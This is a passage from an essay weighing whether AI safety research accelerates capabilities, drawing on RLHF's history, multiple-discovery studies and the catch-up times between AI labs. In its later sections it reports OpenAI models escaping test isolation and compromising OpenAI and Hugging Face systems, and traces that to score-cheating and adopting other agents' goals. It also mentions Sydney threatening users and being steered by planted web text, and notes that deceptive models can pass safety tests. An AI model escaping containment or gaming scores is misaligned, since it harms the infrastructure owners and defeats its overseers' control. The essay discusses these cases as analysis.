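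A delay can also give the author time to find out how big the capabilities gain is. Wentworth expects most secrecy to last just long enough to try an idea on a small case. Even after a successful trial, the gain's long-run value can be uncertain. H3, a design for language models that drew on interpretability research, worried some safety researchers enough to prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post. In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan doubted that H3 should change anyone's view much, beyond showing that such papers exist. The same discussion includes the remark that almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks succumb to the "bitter lesson", which is that simple methods with more computing power tend to win in the end. A design overtaken in this way loses its capabilities gain even if no rival invents the same thing. Attention, the mechanism at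 the heart of today's language models, is one of the exceptions.

Wentworth favours publishing most theoretical work openly because hardly anyone will notice it. Capabilities researchers have learned to ignore clever ideas until somebody shows that they work, so a theorist without a famous name or a striking demonstration has a good deal of privacy by default. Another alignment researcher objected that work nobody notices can't help alignment either. The formula supports this objection. If only a tenth of the possible readers find a paper, both *a* and *c* shrink tenfold, and *a* − *Rc* keeps its sign. Obscurity improves the balance only if alignment researchers are more likely than others to find the paper.

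Wentworth thinks people who have worked through the alignment problem can find relevant but obscure research because they know which questions to search for. But the pioneers of a new kind of AI might find it too. One reply compared them to an engineer who wants to build the first rocket while everyone else is reading about faster trains. The engineer needs heat-resistant tiles and will read even the most obscure papers on them. Wentworth came to agree that this danger was real and that obscurity gives much less protection against such people.

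Secrecy can also reveal information. American and British physicists stopped publishing on atomic energy in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers had stopped appearing in a busy field, and used this as an argument in a letter urging Stalin to build a bomb.

The reader who endorsed "counterfactual differential progress" in reply to Sudhir was more concerned about how secrecy affects the ideas themselves. If alignment plans are discussed only in private, far fewer people look at each one, and good plans are much less likely to get quick attention. The reader had received good private feedback on their own plans, but admitted that a debunking was "always one conversation away".

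This drawback is easy to leave out of the private row in the table. Suppose a plan has an even chance of containing a fatal flaw, which public critics would find in a month and a private circle in a year. Half the time, keeping the plan private means its author spends eleven extra months working on something worthless. A network of researchers at different organisations who share freely among themselves and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities could provide some of the missing criticism. It would also help with the rule's inputs, because an author who shows a result to nobody has to guess alone how much it would add to capabilities and how soon a rival would have found it.

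## How soon others would have made the same capabilities advance

An author who discounts a capabilities gain because others would have made it anyway needs to estimate when they would have made it. AI safety researchers have debated this mostly in the case of RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings. People who wanted to make AI safer developed the method, OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success drew a lot of money into AI. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work is well intentioned but speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If that is true of any single method, it is most likely true of RLHF.

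### From a blog post to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 as the simplest plausible route to alignment he could see. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people often can't judge the consequences of an action and because a system might behave well only until it could safely stop. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 objected on practical grounds, saying that human ratings were too expensive to train on. Christiano wanted to get past that objection so that people would work on the deeper problems.

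Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and considered starting with simulated ratings. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that ratings from real people would be more convincing. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to get high scores from it. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

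Applying RLHF to language models took longer. A prototype that Christiano made in mid-2017 with Alec Radford's help didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. By early 2022 another OpenAI team had used the method to make InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that followed instructions better. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's even when the InstructGPT model was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the same kind of training, on 30 November 2022.

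### Christiano's defence and Habryka's objection

In January 2023 Christiano argued that work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had done little to hasten dangerous AI. He wrote that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' profits because imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers instead of ratings, worked nearly as well. Companies could also use cruder tricks to fix the most obvious problems. As RLHF came to matter more to them, it would also become more certain that somebody else would develop it.

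He also expected safety researchers in general to cause little acceleration, because there are few of them, they aren't trying to speed things up, and each extra person in their field adds less than the last.

He made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. They cover only his own contribution, not everything that followed from RLHF.

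Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by the claim that RLHF wasn't commercially important. He thought it was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. His best guess was that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and he attributed most of that to RLHF.

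Habryka also denied that RLHF was inevitable. He said that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other capabilities lab had set up its own version except Anthropic, which he excluded because many of the same people worked there. The interval was actually about two and a half years, which slightly strengthens his point.

### Who counts as somebody else

Christiano answered that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka wasn't persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano and his colleagues hadn't influenced.

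DeepMind's work on RLHF was not independent of OpenAI's. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, DeepMind researchers presented Sparrow, a chatbot they had trained with RLHF. One of Sparrow's senior authors was Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model team before moving to DeepMind. DeepMind researchers had also worked on the 2017 paper.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had already trained software agents on human feedback in 2009, with a system called TAMER. So others had the basic idea independently, but there is little evidence that anyone independently made it work on large language models before 2022. A company that saw a use for the method might have managed this quickly, and Christiano's defence depends on that.

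In earlier conversations, people working on RLHF had told Habryka that their work mattered partly because it might well not happen without them. He noticed that this was in tension with the claim that others would have done it anyway. Making both claims would mean taking credit for the safety benefits while denying responsibility for the effect on capabilities.

Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually. He said doing it early was valuable because researchers could then start on the next problem, and that his team had done it before it was a big deal commercially. If RLHF came three years early, alignment researchers had three more years to study how it fails, but companies could also use it for those three years. The harm from earlier commercial access is smaller than the benefit to alignment research only if companies had little use for RLHF during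 most of that time.

Christiano conceded that the benefit may have been smaller than he had hoped. He had expected fairly small language models to be enough to get interesting results from more advanced methods, in which AI systems debate each other or break a task into parts for people to check. He underestimated the model size needed by about a factor of 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that did better at a small scale.

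### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He thought that if Habryka credited every other influence on AI investment as generously, the effects would add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain. When he asked how much total investment Habryka had in mind, Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft.

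$10 billion is 2–5% of that total, and Christiano said he could probably agree to an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring general AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated the whole effect of the ChatGPT release at one to four weeks.

Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly towards general AI than most AI investment does, so he multiplied its effect by about 3–5. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies. His own estimate for the acceleration was 8–16 weeks. He was at least as worried that more companies would now compete, and that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the laboratories already in the lead.

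These estimates are for ChatGPT, not RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano credited most of the impact to a free and convenient product that showed the public how good language models had already become. He thought OpenAI could have had a very similar effect by training the model on good example conversations.

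Christiano also expected the public to find out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If he was right, much of the $10 billion would still have arrived, a few months later. He thought it more reasonable to ask how much money had arrived early, and how early.

### What the chatbots showed

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and highly rated outputs, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so comparing the two gives a rough estimate of RLHF's effect. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons in which the RLHF model was better by a real but modest amount. Another participant had tested the older model in conversation and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. Neither comparison isolates RLHF, because OpenAI may have used different data for the newer models, and ChatGPT seemed to remember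 more of a conversation.

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing. It became notorious under its internal name, Sydney, for insulting and threatening users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence for his side, since Microsoft seemed to have used the next best method and got something he called "economically unviable". People had been trying to provoke ChatGPT for months with much less disastrous results.

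Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA didn't, even though neither of them had RLHF. Branwen pointed out that Sydney also read search results, and that users were planting text on the web to steer it. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on GPT-4, so the underlying model was different too. Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges and kept the product online, the sort of crude fix Christiano had described.

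Christiano seems to have the better case on the product. A popular chatbot was probably months away even without RLHF. In 2021 Google had announced LaMDA, a fluent chatbot built without RLHF, but held back from a wide release, so a company mainly had to decide to let everyone use one. Habryka is right that almost nobody outside one group of colleagues was applying RLHF to language models, so the method may have come several years early, but companies had little commercial use for it in most of those years.

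### Discoveries that several people made

Sociologists have collected evidence on the same problem from the history of science. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that an invention becomes more or less inevitable once a culture has the knowledge and tools it depends on.

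In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton described 264 multiple discoveries that he and Elinor Barber had examined, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. He thought that even discoveries with one known discoverer were multiples in principle, because other people working towards the same result usually stop when they see it in print.

In about a fifth of Merton's "multiples", the discoverers were within a year of each other, but in about a third the gap was ten years or more. A historian may reasonably count a discovery as inevitable if someone else made it twelve years later, but a researcher deciding whether to publish a way to make AI more capable can't dismiss a twelve-year delay on the grounds that someone else would have found it anyway.

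These lists are also a biased sample for estimating how replaceable discoveries are. Ogburn and Thomas collected only discoveries with more than one discoverer, so the length of their list can't show what share of all discoveries these make up. Famous simultaneous discoveries are easy to find because people fought over the credit, whereas historians had no dispute to record when nobody else came close to a discovery.

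Derek de Solla Price estimated the missing part in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by imagining 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Several people reach for some of the apples, and no one reaches for others. The table compares the result with Merton's cases.

| Number of discoverers | Price's apples | Merton's discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Not counted |
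| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The model comes close to Merton's numbers for discoveries with two, three and four discoverers. Yet in the model, only one hand reaches 368 (58%) of the 632 apples that anybody reaches. So we would expect this pattern of multiple discoveries even if most discoveries had a single discoverer.

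Merton has more discoveries with five or more discoverers than the model predicts, probably because some problems attract many people and others hardly any. Suppose the number of discoverers follows Price's kind of chance within each group of equally popular problems. If *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the numbers of discoveries with one, two and three discoverers, then, apart from random variation,

*n*₁ ≥ 2*n*₂² / 3*n*₃

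With Merton's figures, *n*₁ is at least 419, or 61% of the total. If historians missed more pairs than triples, the true share with one discoverer would be higher.

But this doesn't refute Merton's argument about people who stop when somebody else publishes. Even if a discovery has one discoverer on record, three other people may have been a month behind. To count them, we need evidence of unfinished or unpublished work.

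### Twin papers and lost races

Michaël Bikard looked for more recent cases in *Idea Twins* (2020). He developed a way to find papers that separate teams published at nearly the same time and that later authors keep citing together in the same brackets, which suggests that other scientists consider them the same discovery. An early version of the method found more than 500 such discoveries. Bikard wanted the pairs as a research tool. For example, when a university and a company make the same discovery, economists can compare how much attention each version gets. The pairs don't measure how common such twins are, but they show that near-ties aren't limited to a few famous scientists.

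In *Scooped!*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein identify research teams that lost a race to publish the same discovery. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, which keeps them confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore find teams that had deposited a structure before a rival's version became public. The losing teams had finished most of the work before they could have copied the answer.

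Being scooped on a protein structure made a team only about 2.5% less likely to publish, and its paper received about a fifth fewer citations. So if the winning team had never existed, another team would usually have published the structure soon afterwards. This is much better evidence of replaceability than a list of famous simultaneous discoveries, although it covers only projects where teams were already competing. Protein structures are also unusually clear targets, because everybody can see which ones are still unsolved. In 2015, by contrast, few people were looking for a way to train language models on human ratings.

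Hill and Stein found in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising proteins attract the most competition and that teams finish work on them faster. If AI research is similar, rivals are especially likely to be close behind when an advance is obviously valuable. If nobody recognises its value beforehand, others could take years longer to make it.

### How quickly AI companies catch up

AI companies now match one another's advances quickly, but much of this is copying. Copying a result usually takes less time than finding it independently, because the copier already knows it can be done.

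Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the best-known recent case. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025. Lee (2025), in *I spent two days testing DeepSeek R1*, judged R1 almost as good as OpenAI's o1. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, called it competitive with OpenAI's models at a fraction of the development cost.

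The lag was longer if we count from when OpenAI had the idea. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising project called Q*, and later that the company had renamed it Strawberry, the project that became o1. R1 came out about 14 months after that first report. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement.

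The same article describes a "four minute mile" effect. When one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and put far more effort into it. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. They knew some features of its design but not the details. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

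The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models* reports that DeepSeek's success in turn prompted companies across the industry to try to replicate R1, and that Meta reportedly set up special teams to study and mimic it. If DeepSeek had kept R1 secret, these companies would still have had OpenAI's example, but they would have known less about how to follow it.

A rival can also train its own model on a leading model's answers, a practice often called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this might let a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. A rival that catches up this way needed the leader's model to do it, so a short gap between the two can be evidence that the leader's work had a large effect on others.

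### How long the leaders stay ahead

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, which gives a broader picture than individual cases. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

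Models with freely downloadable weights are a little further behind. Epoch AI earlier estimated that they trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, and it found an average of four months for early 2026. The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model for cybersecurity was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

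Many of these models must have been in development at the same time. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, a cheaper rival to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, less than a week after Opus 4.6 came out, with no suggestion that Z.ai had borrowed from it. A week is far too short to train a large model, so Z.ai must have done nearly all of the work before then. It could still have learned from earlier models and published research.

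Two companies can tie on an index without having made the same discovery, since one may have improved at programming and the other at mathematics. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied users' votes between models and found that the frontier was becoming more crowded even though developers kept their own strengths. Developers also improved more in categories where they were behind.

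That last result makes replaceability harder to estimate. If a company works harder on programming because a rival has pulled ahead, the rival's advance helped cause the catch-up. Without that advance, the company might have reached the same level later than it did.

### Computing power and a few large ideas

Rivals stay close partly because they can buy the most important input, computing power. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and tried to separate the effects of computing power, techniques that spread through the whole field, and each company's own advantages. For the best models, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Computing power at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while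 shared improvements in technique made it only 7.5 times more effective.

If one company hadn't trained a particular giant model, another with enough chips could probably have trained something similar. This supports Sudhir's view that most capabilities advances are not very counterfactual, at least for advances that come mainly from spending more.

Ideas may spread less reliably. Mertens and colleagues found lasting differences between companies, and among smaller models some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. Not all of these differences come from secret discoveries, since better data or learning from another company's model can also produce them. Still, a company that kept such an advantage for two and a half years must have had something its rivals couldn't easily copy.

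A few ideas also seem to account for most of the progress in technique. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from small language models one at a time and measured how much more computing power the models needed. Most innovations had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. To find out whether these reductions grow with scale, they trained several kinds of model at different sizes and extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023.

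Their reconstruction gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. Two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the gains multiply. Switching from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, gave a factor of 352. Correcting how developers divided computing power between making models larger and training them on more text gave another factor of 3.7.

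The computing budgets of notable models were growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, a factor of 3.7 equals about 11 months of growth, and a factor of 352 equals more than four years. These figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2023. But if the figures are roughly right, anyone asking whether capabilities advances are replaceable has to ask about these two in particular.

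The correction is informative because other people had strong reasons to make it sooner. OpenAI researchers published the original advice in January 2020, and laboratories spent many millions of dollars training models that were too large for the amount of text they used. DeepMind researchers published the correction in March 2022, more than two years later. Any laboratory with a large enough budget for experiments could have found the mistake in the meantime.

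We can only guess how soon others would have invented the transformer. Several groups were already working on attention, its central mechanism, and others were looking for alternatives to LSTMs that would train faster, so somebody would probably have found a comparable design within a few years. But nobody can say whether that design would have scaled as well, and even a one-year delay would have affected the later research that built on the transformer.

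### Two companies and the same kind of discovery

Independent discoveries in AI are hard to confirm because companies usually publish at different times. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. This is a better case because neither company had published first, so neither could have copied the other's paper.

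Cryptographers have been able to study the mathematics in which the weaknesses lie for years. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, once they had capable enough models. This fits Ogburn and Thomas's idea that discoveries become likely when the tools for making them arrive. The companies also seem to expect others to follow, since they moved their plans to replace their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

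We can't measure the delay from the announcement, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates, and did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. They may also have influenced each other indirectly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anyone who read it learned that AI models could find new attacks, which would have been a good reason to look for more.

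This case is also subject to a selection effect. If only one company had found a weakness, there would have been no joint announcement, and that company might have told only the government. The case is good evidence that a rival can be close behind when both have similar models, but not of how often this happens.

### What delay to assume

Sudhir's claim that most capabilities advances would have come anyway is probably true if we go by the number of advances. Many are improvements that several companies are already pursuing, or gains that come mainly from more computing power. If one company didn't make such an advance, a reasonable first guess is that another would make it a few weeks to a few months later, given how quickly the lead now changes hands. That guess would have been too short in 2022, when fewer companies were competing and GPT-4 was about to lead for a year.

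The estimated delay should be longer for a first demonstration that something works. Rivals matched OpenAI's reasoning models within months, but their speed depended on OpenAI having shown that such models were possible. If nobody else is pursuing the approach, a delay of one to several years is more plausible, as with RLHF on language models or the correction that took two years. A safety researcher who accidentally produces such a result could therefore bring it forward by much more than the usual gap between rival models.

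A few advances that others would have taken years to make can account for most of the total effect of publishing capabilities research. Suppose that out of 100 advances, others would have made 90 after two months, eight after nine months and two after five years. The average delay is 3.7 months, and the two slowest advances account for about a third of the total delay. Now suppose those two are also ten times as large as the rest, as a new architecture might be compared with a training trick. If we multiply each advance's size by its delay, the same two account for 83% of the total. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this someone could be right that others would soon have made most of the advances and still badly underestimate the effect of publishing all of them.

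## Which safety research would not have happened anyway

Sudhir's objection to the differential test holds only if safety research is harder to replace than capabilities research. Safety work was plausibly hard to replace when AI companies had little to lose from unsafe models, but by 2026 the companies had strong reasons of their own to pay for some of it.

### Work that companies would have paid for

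An argument published in September 2026 starts from an AI company's commercial reasons to fund safety. Safe models help the company's brand and are less likely to cause harm that leads to lawsuits or regulation. The company will therefore fund safety until another dollar spent on it brings the same commercial return as another dollar spent on capabilities. If a charity then pays for safety work the company was about to do, such as training models not to take harmful actions, the company can skip that work, and the charity adds roughly nothing.

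Safety research that a company would otherwise have paid for itself may do slight harm, because the company can spend the money it saves on developing AI faster. A talented person who takes a safety job out of concern about AI risk can have the same effect, if the company would have had to pay more for someone equally good. Published research saves money at every company that uses it.

Suppose a company has $100 million for research, spends $6 million of it on safety and the rest on capabilities, and would keep the same proportions if it had more. Outsiders then do $1 million of safety work that the company would otherwise have bought. The company is now in the same position as if it had $101 million. It wants $6.06 million of safety work in total and already has $1 million, so it cuts its own safety spending to $5.06 million. The outsiders' $1 million has added $60,000 to safety and $940,000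 to capabilities.

Sudhir thinks alignment is a luxury good for the company, meaning that spending on it rises faster than the budget. Even if it rises twice as fast, only $120,000 of the $1 million stays in safety.

The 6% in this example is roughly the share of AI research and development compute that Anthropic used for safety in one week of July 2026, according to 杨's news report *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so this share doesn't represent the company's whole safety effort.

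The harm from freed money is probably small. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In Gan's baseline, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Suppose outside work lets the company cut its safety share by a fifth, from 5% to 4%, and move that compute to capabilities. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so the pace rises by about 1% and the company finishes a little over three days sooner. If the freed compute goes to customers instead, capabilities research doesn't speed up. The side effect is also minor according to the September argument, because companies' safety budgets are small.

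The claim that outside work adds nothing depends more on whether it replaces the company's own work or makes more of that work worthwhile. A published method for finding hidden objectives in a model might lead a company to hire people to use it, which would raise its safety spending. Another writer on AI safety worries about this response. When researchers show that models need more safeguards, cautious companies adopt them and slow down, while reckless companies carry on and may take the lead. That would be a serious problem, but in this case outside research leads companies to spend more on safety instead of saving them money.

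The September argument has several qualifications. Safety researchers who care about catastrophic risk may do better work than commercial pressure requires. Their concern matters because someone who only wants a good score on a safety test might cover up a problem and end up with a deceptive AI. Some companies may also spend more on preventing catastrophe than their commercial interests require. And if a company really acts for the good of humanity, saving it money is a benefit.

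The author doesn't think this effect has distorted much past funding, because companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to catastrophic risk until recently. That changed with the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

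OpenAI already had safeguards that would have helped, but it had applied them to its products and not to these internal tests. It later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. This fits the September argument well, because OpenAI had protected its customers from this behaviour without help from charities but left a gap where no customers were involved. Outside work on that gap would have been much harder to replace than more work on the chatbot.

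### When fewer failures mean less pressure

The September argument includes a second reason why safety work may achieve less than it seems to. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of risk, so they put more effort into safety. That effort reduces visible failures, and concern and effort then fall again. The author compares this to a thermostat. A funder who prevents a failure also prevents the reaction to it, so even safety work that nobody else would have done may make little difference in the long run.

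After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI reports that the response significantly delayed its frontier research. In this case, a visible failure both increased safety work and slowed capabilities work.

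The effect on governments is less clear. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July that named the incident as an example. But the draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the incident can't have been the sponsors' reason for writing the bill.

The author acknowledges that the thermostat is unreliable. Reactions can come late or go too far. People also respond to how safe AI seems, and a system that only pretends to be well behaved produces few warnings. Once AI systems can take over, the mechanism stops working, because the next failure might be a takeover that leaves nobody able to respond. Leaving small problems alone also doesn't reliably produce a big warning, since small failures may prompt enough safety work to prevent the large one.

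Some safety work makes failures easier to see. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm in July, and researchers who demonstrate a dangerous behaviour in a test give people a warning without a real accident. Long-term alignment research and ways to verify treaties hardly change the number of near-term failures, so the thermostat argument doesn't count against them. The argument applies most strongly to work that makes today's models look well behaved, which is also the work companies have the most reason to pay for.

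### Who benefits from a result

An earlier argument, based on who benefits from a piece of safety research, leads to a similar conclusion. Only a few companies can build large commercial language models. If one of them stops its model from making racist remarks, it gets a product it can sell, and the fix may not help much with other safety problems. The company therefore keeps much of the benefit and has a good reason to pay for the work.

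A theory of how very powerful agents behave might apply to many kinds of AI, and anyone could use it without leaving less for others. Markets tend to supply too little of goods like this, which economists call public goods. The theory might also become useful only when models are much stronger than today's. On this argument, companies are less likely to do theoretical safety research than empirical work on present models, so the theoretical research adds more to the total.

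It is harder to say whether interpretability research would have happened anyway. It can apply to many models, but it can also help a company find faults in its own. In an online discussion, a sceptic doubted that the AI safety community had done much to cause it, since companies already had a market incentive to look inside their models. A defender first answered that interpretability was making progress, citing an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with access to the model's internals and training data could find the objective, while a team that could only question the model failed. The sceptic found the setup artificial. Another participant pointed out that the defender hadn't addressed the sceptic's doubt, because a field can make progress even if the safety community didn't start it earlier or make it grow faster.

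The defender then compared the companies by how often other researchers had cited their recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were cited more than OpenAI, and all three were cited far more than the rest, which roughly matched a rating of how seriously each company took safety. If commercial incentives alone explained the research, OpenAI should have had as much reason to do it as Anthropic, so the comparison is some evidence that concern about safety made a difference. But citation counts from one year can't show when the field would have started without the safety community. Even if companies would have developed a method in 2025 anyway, the safety community could have contributed by developing it five years earlier.

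### Five kinds of safety work under both tests

The table gives rough verdicts on five kinds of work. Individual projects in each row will differ.

| Kind of work | Does it advance safety more than capabilities? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and disinformation | Usually, because it adds little to capabilities | Often, where companies fear bad publicity or lawsuits |
| Training current models to behave | Often not, because better-behaved models are also more useful | Mostly, because companies need it to sell their products |
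| Interpretability | Usually, though it sometimes inspires new designs | Disputed |
| Evaluations | Usually, though they can reveal how to get more out of a model | Routine tests, yes; independent ones, much less often |
| Theory of agents | Usually, until it produces a major insight | Rarely, because it has little commercial use today |

The two tests agree more often than Sudhir's complaint suggests. Research on training current models to behave well tends to do badly on both. Ren and colleagues found that models' scores for pleasing users in conversation rise with their capabilities, and companies would pay for most of this training anyway. Theoretical research on agents does well on both tests as long as nobody can use it to build anything.

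Evaluations can look good or bad on either test, depending on the details. One critic of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, argues that evaluators who fail to draw out a model's full abilities make people too confident that it is safe, while those who succeed publicly show how to make it more capable. One reply was that evaluators may not need much ingenuity. With a minimal setup and a single tool, Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on a well-known programming benchmark, compared with 74% for the better result. OpenAI also puts far more work into improving its models after their initial training than METR puts into drawing out their abilities. If the reply is right, most of the capability gains from METR's work would have happened anyway.

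METR is also known for a chart showing the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Some people have used the chart to argue for building AI faster. A differential test that only compares models' scores before and after a piece of research can't detect this kind of effect.

Companies need evaluations to decide when to release a product, but they can't supply an outsider's judgement of themselves. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. OpenAI could have hired more staff to study the incident, but their findings would have carried less weight with anybody who distrusted OpenAI. An independent evaluator can still be replaceable if another is available.

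### Is the harmless work useless?

Sudhir's claim that the differential test favours "harmless but useless work" is partly right. Bias research does pass easily. But Sudhir's more controversial example, safety research closely tied to present systems, often fails. A funder who rejected all research that also advanced capabilities would have turned down RLHF but accepted most theory of agents, which has so far led to few capabilities gains. The test does discourage the research Sudhir most wants to protect, in which someone has to imagine a more powerful architecture to work out how to align it. But that is a much smaller part of safety research than Sudhir suggests.

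Bias and disinformation research can also be useful even if it does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. If a model unfairly rejects someone's loan application, that person is harmed whether or not a dangerous AI arrives ten years later. A funder who only wants to reduce extinction risk can reasonably spend money elsewhere, but that choice is not evidence that the research fails to achieve what it is meant to. Much of this research may also be hard to replace. Companies have reason to remove biases that embarrass them, but less reason to look for those that nobody has noticed, or to publish what they find.

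The case for studying present models is stronger, even for someone concerned only with catastrophe. If companies build dangerously powerful AI with roughly today's methods, many lessons from today's models will carry over. OpenAI traced the July incident to patterns including cheating to get a high score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, and taking on goals from other AI agents. Researchers can study how training produces such behaviour in existing systems and find out fairly quickly when a proposed fix doesn't work, whereas a theorist might spend years on a wrong idea with no experiment to expose it. Sudhir may be right that some lessons won't apply to a new architecture, but nobody knows when one will arrive.

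Even useless research crowds out better work only if it takes people or money that would otherwise have gone to that work. Someone who studies discrimination in hiring software probably wouldn't switch to the theory of agents if their grant disappeared. Crowding out is more plausible when a charity has a fixed budget, because a grant for one project leaves less money for others.

Safety's share of machine learning conference papers has risen quickly since 2019, even in a count that excludes work on fairness. That makes it unlikely that harmless topics have taken over the whole field, though ambitious theory may still have become a smaller share of safety research.

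The counterfactual test better supports part of Sudhir's worry. If charities pay for harmless work that companies would have done for commercial reasons, they have less money for work that nobody else will do. They could make this mistake without using the differential test, by funding whatever makes current models look safer.

### Original work has original by-products

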